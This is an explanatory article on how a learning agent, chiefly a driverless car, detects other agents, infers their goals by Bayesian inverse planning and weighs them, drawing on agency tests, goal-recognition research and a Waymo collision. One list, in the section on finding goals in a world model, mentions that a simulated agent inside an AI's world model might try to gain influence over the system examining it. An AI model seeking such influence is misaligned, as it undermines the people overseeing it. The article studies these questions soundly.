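# How a learning agent detects other agents, infers their goals and takes those goals into account

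## The task: noticing others, inferring their goals, giving those goals weight

In computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a game-playing program or a driverless car. Most agents share their surroundings with others. To act well, an agent has to find out who else is there, work out what they are trying to do, and decide how much weight to give their goals in its own choices.

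Suppose a driverless car is going down a narrow street at 40 km/h, with a van parked on the right. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb a little beyond the van, and there may be another behind it, hidden from the car's cameras and laser scanners. Engineers call this blocking of a sensor's view occlusion. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of designs for driving software, gives 90 milliseconds as the limit for producing a control signal at that speed, during which the car travels a metre.

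In this scene, the car is the observing agent and the people around it are the other agents. The car first has to detect them. It must recognise the upright shape at the kerb as a person and not a litter bin, and allow for the possibility that somebody is behind the van. It then has to infer the pedestrian's goal. She may want to reach the far pavement, or she may be waiting for a bus. Finally, it has to weigh her goal against the passenger's time when deciding whether to slow down and let her cross.

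### How a mistake travels

Some invented numbers show how the steps depend on each other. Say that giving way costs the passenger 4 seconds and saves the pedestrian 10, if she does want to cross. The car puts the chance of that at one half, so the expected benefit to her is 5 seconds. The social weight is the factor by which the car multiplies this benefit before comparing it with its own cost. At a weight of 1 the car gives way, since 5 exceeds 4. At a weight of 0.5 it drives on. (The sum leaves out collisions, which the car should avoid whatever weight it gives to anyone's convenience.)

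Suppose instead that the car's inference is wrong and it puts the chance at one fifth. The expected benefit falls to 2 seconds, and even a car with a social weight of 1 drives on. If the car mistakes her for a litter bin, it counts no benefit to her at all, so no social weight, however large, makes a difference. In each case an onlooker sees a car drive past a waiting pedestrian and cannot tell from this which step failed.

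*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* notes that errors in perception carry over into planning and control. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which presents a system that joins perception and prediction, grants that separate modules are easier to upgrade and make faults easier to trace. But it argues that nobody has shown a practical way to stop errors from building up between them in real time. One module also often passes the next only a few figures, such as position, velocity and distance, so a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder can be lost before it reaches the software that predicts their movements.

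An agent can infer another's goals without giving them any weight. A poker player infers an opponent's intentions in order to take the opponent's money, and a car that predicts pedestrians very well might use the predictions only to get past them. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same goal-inferring method in games where two players share a reward and in a game where they compete.

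### States, percepts and policies

The formal vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) sets out the standard terms for several learning agents. The state is the full configuration of the world at one moment. In the street example, it includes the position and speed of the car, the van and every pedestrian, even the one behind the van. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

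With one agent, the next state depends on the current state and on what that agent does. With several it depends on what they all do at once. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has $N$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and two kinds of function:

$$T(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N) \qquad R_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, s')$$

The function $T$ gives the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ when the agents take actions $a_1$ to $a_N$, and $R_i$ gives the reward that agent $i$ then receives. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

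The car receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment, rather than the state itself. This is called partial observability. The percept can be exactly the same whether or not there is a child behind the van. An agent that relies on the percept alone will then act the same way in both cases, even if the best actions differ. As Maisonhaute and colleagues point out, knowing the best action for every state doesn't help an agent that cannot tell which state it is in.

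One remedy is to assign probabilities to the possible states and revise them as percepts come in. The probability before a new percept is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 vans parked on this street hide a person about to step out, so the prior is 2%. An oncoming driver, who can see behind the van, brakes for no reason visible to the car. Suppose drivers do this half the time when somebody is there and 5% of the time when nobody is. Among 1,000 vans, drivers would brake at 10 that hide a person and 49 that don't, so the posterior is 10 in 59, or about 17%. The car can revise the probabilities of candidate goals in the same way, if it can estimate how likely a pedestrian's movements would be under each goal.

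An agent may see everything physical around it and still not see another agent's goal. In the games that Raileanu and colleagues designed, both players see the whole board but not each other's goals, although each player's reward depends on both goals. Much of the research on inference similarly assumes that detection is already solved. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in their broad survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, assume that the observing agent has some way to identify what the others are doing. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition ...*, give their program a complete record of everybody's movements and a finite list of goals. The program must also work out which agents are acting together. This matters in the street too, since the two pedestrians may be a parent and a child.

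### Goals, intentions, beliefs and rewards

A goal is a state of the world that another agent is trying to bring about. For a pedestrian at the kerb, it is to be on the far pavement. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Fraga Pereira, 2021) defines goal recognition as inferring the goal from a set of hypotheses, a model of how the environment works and a sequence of observations. Goals nest inside one another. In an example from the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, going to the bakery is the goal of leaving the house and also a step towards getting bread. Crossing the road is likewise both a goal and a step towards a further one, so the observing agent has to pick the level that matters for its own next move.

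An intention is narrower than a goal, because it covers only what the pedestrian is going to do next. Two people may both want to reach the far pavement, but one is going to step out in front of the car and the other is going to let it pass.

Her beliefs explain much of the difference. She may step out because she believes the car has detected her and will stop, or because she hasn't noticed the car. Her goal and movement are the same in both cases, but only in the first is she likely to watch the car and jump back if it doesn't slow down.

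A reward function specifies much more than a single goal. It assigns a number to every outcome, and so determines how long she would wait to avoid a given risk on any street. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a car joining a busy motorway to show how much a reward function must include. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 for each action that takes it further away. That still leaves out any preference for a safe gap in front and behind.

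Researchers don't reliably distinguish between these words. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* reports that several authors advise against using "intention" because its definition varies so much, even within one field. Some research on pedestrians does separate intention from behaviour. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes the inner decision to cross from the forecast that a person will be on the road, and PIE, a collection of street video, has separate labels for the intention and the act, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). But *NightSteps* (2026), a set of night-time recordings for predicting "crossing intention", labels each pedestrian 1 or 0 by whether the person actually crosses, so somebody who wants to cross but changes their mind and stays on the pavement gets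 a 0. A high score on such labels shows that a program can predict behaviour, but it is little evidence that the program can identify anyone's goal.

### Why other agents are not scenery

A simpler design would skip inference. The car could treat pedestrians like rain, as a part of the environment with regular patterns, and learn from experience which of its own actions work well near them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that this kind of ordinary single-agent learning suffices as long as the other agents are not learning and follow a fixed policy with some randomness.

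The condition fails as soon as the others adapt. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other learns to play paper and wins every round. Then the first player, who is also learning, switches to scissors, and paper loses every round even though neither the second player's strategy nor the rules have changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the objective environment stay the same, because the other agents have updated their policies. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. If pedestrians found out that driverless cars always stop, for example, they might begin to step out sooner, and the car's experience would no longer match their behavior.

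How much this matters in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, says that learners that ignore the problem may never settle on a stable policy but sometimes do well enough anyway. According to Albrecht and Stone, early work on modelling other agents also assumed that those agents' behaviour was fixed, to avoid the extra work of tracking changes.

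Another argument for inferring goals holds even if nobody learns anything. Suppose the city puts a railing along the kerb. A record of where people used to step out is now useless, but knowing that they want to reach the far pavement still helps predict that they will walk to the gap in the railing. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that a small change in the environment can ruin a learned policy but leave the reward function behind it intact. The argument doesn't rule out that a program might get by without any notion of goals if it had enough recordings, including some with railings.

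### Where the question came from

The earliest formal work was "fictitious play", which Albrecht and Stone date to 1951. Each player of a game models the other only by how often that player has made each move in the past, without representing the player's goals.

Research on inferring goals began with plan recognition, the attempt to work out what somebody is doing and why from their actions so far. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) traces it to BELIEVER, a 1978 system whose designers first ran experiments on people. Subjects read a sequence of actions and stopped at intervals to summarise what the actor was trying to do. They committed to a single guess, often a sketchy one ("John is getting something to eat"), and replaced it when a later action didn't fit. Most programs since then have instead kept a list of candidates and narrowed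 it down. In the 1980s Henry Kautz recast the task as logical deduction over a hierarchy of possible plans, which had to be written by hand. By 2009 several groups had replaced this plan library with a program that computes what an agent with each candidate goal would sensibly do, an approach known as inverse planning.

Blaylock also explains a distinction from those years that still matters in traffic. In keyhole recognition, the actor doesn't know about the observer or doesn't care, like a pedestrian absorbed in her phone. In intended recognition, the actor is trying to be understood, like a pedestrian who catches a driver's eye and raises a hand.

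Psychologists came to the question separately. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and an observer can use them to make predictions. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, froze each tape before he succeeded, and offered her two photographs, one showing the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem.

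Premack and Woodruff accepted that their experiment could not distinguish between three explanations of Sarah's choices. She might have understood what the man wanted and what he knew. She might have picked what she would have done in his place, which requires a sense of his purpose but not of what he knew. Or she might have recognised a familiar sequence and completed it. The same doubt applies to machines. A program trained on thousands of street recordings may only be completing familiar sequences. Raileanu and colleagues built theirs to put itself in the other player's place, inferring that player's goal from what its own goal would have been had it acted the same way.

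Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a whole reward function from behaviour. Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly to model how people and animals behave. Usually many reward functions would make a given policy the best one, and Andrew Ng and Russell's later paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all of them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions in every case they cover. For example, it can show that no amount of watching will distinguish two goals that require the same movements. But we have to observe real pedestrians to find out whether they meet the assumptions.

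In simulated games, the experimenter assigns the goals and can therefore check whether an agent infers them correctly. The experimenter can also remove one part of a program and run the game again to see what that part contributed. The weakness is that in most studies of this kind, as Maisonhaute and colleagues note, agents train against others that use the same learning algorithm, so their success may partly come from having trained with similar agents.

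To compare a program with human observers, researchers show both the same scenes and measure how closely their judgements agree. People can all be wrong in the same way, so a program can agree with them and still be inaccurate. A good study therefore uses scenes in which the experimenter knows the true goal.

Traffic studies use recordings of real streets. A recording can show whether a program was right about a hidden person, for example when a pedestrian later walks out from behind a van. It usually can't show whether the program inferred that person's goal correctly, because it captures what people did and seldom what they wanted. Recorded pedestrians also can't respond to the program being tested, so they take the same steps whether or not it would have braked.

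Driverless cars in service encounter people who do respond to them, and mistakes can cause injuries. Injury rates depend on how well a car notices people, infers their goals and gives those goals weight, but also on its brakes, the choice of streets and the behaviour of other drivers, so they cannot isolate a failure of inference. A crash investigation can sometimes identify such a failure, but only for the crash it covers.

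## Theory: telling an agent from an object

A self-driving car has to treat a shape at the kerb as having goals before it can infer where the shape is trying to go. A plastic bag blowing across the road moves, stops and changes direction, just as a pedestrian does. People usually tell the two apart without effort, but a program needs a rule. Researchers have worked out two such rules mathematically, and they classify some ordinary objects, such as thermostats, differently.

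### Comparing two explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people use physics to predict a falling stone, but predict an animal or another person by asking what it wants and believes, then working out what it would sensibly do. In Dennett's view, whether something counts as an agent depends on which way of predicting it is more useful. Physics is more useful for a thrown stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple.

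Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The observer scores the same behaviour under both descriptions. If $x$ stands for the inputs a thing has received and $y$ for what it has done, the two scores are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

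Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that rule $d$ gives to the behaviour, and $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it would come from an agent with goal $u$ that usually, but not always, picks the best action. The weights $w$ express how plausible each rule or goal was beforehand. If agent and device were equally likely at the start, the posterior is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

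They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description had four candidate goals, one for each balloon. The device description covered every rule that picks the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules of this kind alone. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about $e^{-11.3}$ under the agent description and about $e^{-18.2}$ under the device description. Any exact sequence of moves would have a low probability, but the ratio of about 940 to 1 makes the posterior for "agent" 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the ratio was more than 250 million to 1 in favour of the device description.

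The device description gives the direct path a low probability because it spreads its probability over many possible behaviours. The agent description puts most of its probability on a few paths, so it fits better when the triangle takes one of them.

The method also tolerates some inefficiency. It still classified a triangle as an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. Another triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description explained this path worse than the device description did, but it explained the path far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. A self-driving car would need the same allowance for a pedestrian who steps into the road and then goes back for a dropped glove.

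Whether something is classified as an agent or a device depends on which goals are on the list. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't one of the four goals, so the calculation didn't test that description. A program might also classify a pedestrian walking to her parked car as a device if the only goals on its list are far pavements and bus stops. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. Their probability is explicitly subjective and includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

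### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The calculation above considers only what a thing actually does, so it may mistake an accident for a purpose. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe and so reduces the flow of water perfectly. They add that the comparison reveals little when only a few behaviours are possible. If the car detects only whether somebody steps out or stays put, the behaviour is already so simple that mentioning a goal can't make the description any shorter.

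*Discovering Agents* defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if somebody widened the pipe.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$), and going left 30%. The experimenter then reverses the odds and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on what its actions lead to.

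Further experiments can show which outcome the mouse cares about. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it should again switch direction. But if the experimenter also makes getting the cheese no longer depend on where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the cheese was its goal and that its position was only a means of getting it.

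For a thermostat, the equivalent experiment is to replace the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat trained software the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. Another driverless car, with its software fixed at the factory, might therefore fail the test when considered without its training process, even while it is plainly heading for the station.

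A pedestrian passes the test easily. When the railing from the earlier example blocks her direct route, she heads for the gap, while a litter bin stays where it is. But she has to know about the railing. If she is looking at her phone as she walks up to it, the test may not identify her as an agent. Kenton and colleagues note, however, that it is easy to tell a person about a change in plain words.

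The procedure provably identifies every agent and its goal if, among other assumptions, each agent makes the best possible choice in every situation. Under weaker conditions, it still finds the decisions that agents make, but it can also report decisions where there are none.

### Watching and intervening

Orseau and colleagues' test requires a record of what a thing did and enough knowledge of its surroundings to work out the best moves for each goal. A car can gather this from its sensors as it drives. Kenton and colleagues' test requires experiments, and a car can't block people's routes, or change what happens when they step into the road, to see whether they adapt. It might learn something by comparing recordings from before and after a railing went up, but other things may have changed too. Kenton and colleagues leave open when agents could be identified from observation alone.

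*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether something is an agent with a scale. The score is how much better than chance we can predict something's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score also falls when a goal becomes easier to reach, since reaching it is then weaker evidence of trying.

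Even this measure can't be computed from recordings alone, because it requires trying other policies in the same environment. That could be done safely in a simulator. But MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions may still be needed to distinguish a true goal from one that happened to fit the behaviour in the situations observed.

### Finding people inside a world model

A more ambitious proposal, *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), came out of a training programme for AI alignment research. It concerns an AI system with a world model, a component that learns to predict what the system will perceive next. If that component predicts well in a world with people, it presumably represents them in some way. The proposal is to search the world model for everything that behaves like an agent, pick out one human (the operator), infer what that person wants and have the system pursue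 it.

The search relies on a mathematical measure of competence. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does,

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 P_{\pi'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}\,U(\pi')\,\big]$$

where $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random. If only one random policy in 1,024 gets a pedestrian to the far pavement as well as her own does, $g$ is 10. The system then weighs each candidate utility function by $2^{g(\pi \mid U)} \times 2^{-K(U)}$, where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A goal that takes one more bit to write down gets the same weight only if her behaviour serves it twice as exceptionally, at one random policy in 2,048.

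The advantage over looking for some typical structure is that $g$ measures only how well a computation achieves goals. It should therefore still work if the system represents people in a way that no human would recognise. But the proposal's three writers had tested the idea only on a very small example, and they list serious difficulties:

- Nobody knows, even in principle, how to list all the computations going on inside a neural network's world model, which the search requires.
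- The search might turn up chess programs, thermometers or evolution, some of them more competent than people and with simpler goals, so the step that picks out the operator would have to be very reliable.
- People may not behave as if they had any single utility function, in which case the system might infer one that the operator would reject.
- A simulated agent inside the world model might try to gain influence over the system that is examining it.

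One reader asked why anyone would need the formula. If researchers could find agents in a world model, they could presumably see which one becomes active when the system talks to the operator, and read off that agent's preferences. One of the writers agreed that identifying the operator would work roughly this way, but said the formula is meant to make agents easier to find. Given a way to go through the computations, researchers could use it to filter out the incompetent ones without having to understand the network in depth. This doesn't resolve the first difficulty on the list, on which the rest of the proposal depends.

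### Where the tests go wrong

Objects that look purposeful are the obvious source of false positives. A shopping trolley rolling down a slope towards a gap between two cars moves much like a person heading for it. Adding the slope to the device description should remove this error, as physics does for Dennett's stone, but only if the car has information about the slope.

A harder problem is that every behaviour fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that anything counts as a perfectly rational agent if it is indifferent between all outcomes. This description is never wrong, because it predicts nothing useful. The paper excludes it by requiring that an agent behave differently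 in at least two situations.

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw the boundary between the thing and its surroundings, or which goals count as meaningful. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, likewise argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether a thermostat has a goal. A car that only has to predict movements can use whichever description predicts better. But the question still matters when the car decides how much weight to give a goal, because treating a thing as an agent can make it easy to predict even if the thing loses nothing by waiting.

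People who stand still cause the opposite error, in which an agent is mistaken for an object. Suppose a woman waits at the kerb for ten seconds. The rule "never move" predicts this perfectly, as it does for a litter bin. The goal of reaching the far pavement predicts it only if the traffic makes waiting sensible. If the list of goals includes waiting for a bus, both descriptions predict her stillness well, so observing it barely changes the odds that she is an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard give the extreme case of a "cheese-craving stone", which cannot move at all, so doing its best to reach the cheese looks exactly like doing nothing. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero for any goal that a thing cannot affect, so the stone scores zero for reaching the cheese. They also warn that a lack of evidence for goals isn't evidence that there are none, which applies to the woman at the kerb. The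 causal test would correctly identify her as an agent, since she would walk off if the bus stop moved, but running the test would require moving the bus stop.

A person standing still differs from a stone because she could walk if she wanted to. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system is capable of and then assesses how far it uses those capabilities towards a goal. A car does something similar when it recognises a human shape, because it can then infer that the motionless thing can start moving.

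It can be unclear whether a group is one agent or several. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure wrongly merges two agents into one when both want exactly the same thing. For example, it might count a parent and child crossing the road together as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues think merging is correct when treating the group as one rational agent predicts what the group does. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided the level, their error was 89% lower than if they had assumed that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9% higher.

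How a group makes decisions affects whether it behaves like one agent. While the parent holds the child's hand, one decision moves them both, so describing them as one agent should predict their movements well. This stops working when the child lets go, which is also when it matters most that the car tracks two people separately.

### What cars do instead

Driving software skips all of this. It sorts what the sensors detect into categories learned from labelled examples, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and the category affects how the car predicts and responds. This method can work from a single image, so it can recognise a person who is standing still, and it is fast enough for the fraction of a second a car has to react. But it doesn't test whether the object is an agent. The car may be as cautious around a shop-window dummy as around a person, and it may not be cautious enough around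 something with a goal if no category suits it or if the software keeps reclassifying it, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A machine can be classified as an inanimate object even while a person is controlling it. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a minor collision on 27 December 2024. A small delivery robot was crossing a street at night under a remote supervisor's control. It reached the kerb, backed up to correct its position and set off towards the ramp. A driverless Waymo taxi turning right braked hard and hit it at 4 miles per hour, damaging neither vehicle. Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the software is more cautious around pedestrians and children.

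Calling the robot "inanimate" was accurate but left out its goal, which mattered for predicting its next move. The goal of getting onto the pavement explains why it backed away from the kerb and then drove towards the ramp, whereas an object with no goal would have no particular reason to do either. Even so, a test for agency might not have prevented the collision. By Waymo's account, the robot had paused and then drove into the turning lane just as the taxi entered the junction, so the taxi might have had too little time to stop even if it had worked out the robot's goal.

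## Theory: deducing a goal by asking what it would make sense to do

Suppose the car has recognised the shape at the kerb as a person. It can't see where she wants to go, but it can infer this from her steps, because people mostly take steps that bring them closer to what they want. In inverse planning, the car works out what a sensible person would do for each goal on a list, then checks how well each prediction fits what she did.

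*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring a goal from actions, which it calls inverse planning, to vision. Computer graphics turns a description of objects into an image, and the visual system has to work back from the image to the objects. The paper presents inverse planning as a model of human observers, and the model closely matched their judgements in simple mazes. A machine can do the same calculation.

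### The calculation

Deducing a goal starts with ordinary planning. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the goal is $g$ and the agent then pursues $g$ as well as it can. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, until the agent reaches its goal, each step has a reward of $-1$, or $-\sqrt{2}$ on the diagonal, and standing still also has a reward of $-1$. The value of a step is therefore minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that step.

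Since people don't always take the best step, the next formula turns values into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

A better action gets a higher probability, but a worse one never gets zero. This assumption is known as noisy rationality, and the number $\beta$ (beta) determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each goal after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$:

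$$P(g \mid a_1, \ldots, a_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the car computes the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Take the pedestrian a little earlier, while she is still some way from the kerb. She wants either to cross or to walk on along the pavement, and the car considers both equally likely. With each step she can move towards the kerb or along it. If she wants to cross, a step towards the kerb is worth 2 units more than a step along it. If she wants to walk on, it is worth 2 units less. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she steps towards the kerb is

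$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1} \approx 0.88 \text{ if she wants to cross, and } \frac{1}{e^{2}+1} \approx 0.12 \text{ if she doesn't.}$$

After she takes one such step, the posterior for crossing is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88, because the two goals started out equally likely. Each step towards the kerb multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, so after a second step the odds are about 55 to 1 and the posterior is 0.98.

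One step can be enough to change what the car does. In the earlier calculation, giving way delayed the passenger by 4 seconds and saved the pedestrian 10 if she wanted to cross. With a social weight of 0.5 and even odds that she did, the car drove on. When the probability rises to 0.88, her expected benefit is 8.8 seconds. Weighted by 0.5, that is 4.4 seconds, which exceeds the passenger's delay, so the car gives way.

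The posterior also depends on the prior. If only one in ten people on this stretch of pavement wants to cross, the posterior is 0.45 after one step towards the kerb and 0.86 after two. The car can also use the posterior to predict her next move, by averaging over the goals. With even prior odds, the chance that she follows one step towards the kerb with another is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79.

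The values depend on the surroundings, so the same steps can be evidence for different goals in different places. If she walks past a gap in a railing, that counts against crossing as her goal, because going through the gap would have been shorter. Without the railing, walking the same few metres would give the car much weaker evidence.

### How consistent is she?

At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the car learns nothing from watching and the posterior stays at 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ the posterior reaches 0.98 after twenty steps towards the kerb, compared with two steps at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 5$ it reaches 0.99995 after one step.

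As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent always takes the best action, and one step in the wrong direction rules out a goal. This makes the method brittle. Suppose the pedestrian takes one step towards the kerb and then one along it to avoid a puddle. A perfectly rational person with either goal would never take both steps, so both goals get a probability of zero and the formula gives no answer. With $\beta = 1$, the two steps cancel out and the posterior returns to 0.5.

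A car that assumes the wrong value of $\beta$ will be too confident or not confident enough. If the pedestrian is a wanderer with $\beta = 0.25$, the correct posterior after one step is 0.62, which makes the expected benefit 6.2 seconds. Half of that is less than 4, so the car should drive on, but a car that assumes $\beta = 1$ would stop after seeing the same step.

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. If she has a single fixed goal, the only explanation is a low $\beta$, meaning that she pursues her goal very erratically. They therefore tried two richer models. In one, the agent has a small fixed probability of changing its goal after each step. In the other, it may have a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter.

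If the goal can change, recent steps count for more. Suppose there is a 25% chance after each step that the pedestrian chooses again between crossing and walking on. If she takes one step towards the kerb and then one along it, the posterior probability that she wants to cross is 0.33, instead of the 0.5 it would be if her goal were fixed. If she chooses again after every step, only her last step counts.

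### Using a planner instead of a table

Computing a value for every action in every state is practical in a maze of 17 by 9 squares, but the number of states grows very quickly as a scene gains movable objects. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to avoid the table. A planner is a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. For each candidate goal $g$ and observed actions $O$, they run one twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in the right order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost determines how likely the observations are:

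$$\Delta_g = c(g, O) - c(g, \text{not } O) \qquad P(O \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta_g}}$$

Bayes' rule then works as before. The planner doesn't need to be modified, because the problem description includes an added marker that becomes true only when a plan has gone through all the observed actions. Running the planner twice, to reach the goal once with the marker true and once with it false, gives the two plans.

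In the main example, an agent wanders across an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F. After six moves, the best route to A that includes those moves costs 11.2, and the best that doesn't costs 8.1, a difference of about 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the observed moves have a probability of 0.04 if the goal is A and 0.30 if it is C, so C is over seven times as likely as A. Later moves make E the most likely goal, and the agent does end up there. An earlier version of the method from 2009 accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations, so it would have rejected all six.

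The best plan that fits the observed actions should be compared with the best plan that doesn't fit them. Comparing it with the best plan of any kind can fail to separate the goals. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally goes up one square, and its possible goals are straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right. Going up lies on a shortest route to each goal, so for all three the best plan that fits is as short as the best plan of any kind. But any route to the goal straight ahead that doesn't start by going up is at least two steps longer, while the other two goals have equally short routes that start sideways. The move therefore favours the goal straight ahead.

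The shortcut leaves out the number of plans. If four plans for a goal are equally good and only one fits the observations, the observations should be a third as likely as their absence. The formula gives even odds because it compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't.

Speed is a bigger obstacle in traffic. In one test by Ramírez and Geffner, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and inferring the word took 40 planner runs. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan and a record of every action the agent took, the right word was always among the top-ranked, but each problem took 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds and ranked the right word among the top in 73% of problems. Computers have become much faster since, and a problem with only two goals took under two seconds even then,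 but a driverless car has about 90 milliseconds. The method also assumes that actions have certain effects and that both observer and agent know the full starting situation.

### Learned policies

Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, moved the heavy computation to before the observer sees anyone. Their program, GRAQL, learns to reach each candidate goal by trial and error. It gets a reward of 100 for arriving and nothing otherwise, and the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. This produces a table of values for each goal. To recognise a goal, GRAQL looks up the observed actions in every table and picks the goal whose table fits them best.

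Amado and colleagues tried three measures of fit. One adds up the values of the observed actions. Another, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the observed actions with a policy derived from the table. The third is the point at which that policy first gives the observed action a probability of 10% or less.

To get a policy from a table, GRAQL divides each action's value by the sum of the values of all actions. This is nearly equivalent to the noisy-rationality formula, although it has no exponential. In a world without chance, each extra step to the goal multiplies an accurate value by 0.9, so the two match exactly with $\beta = -\ln 0.9$, about 0.1 per step, which describes a rather careless actor.

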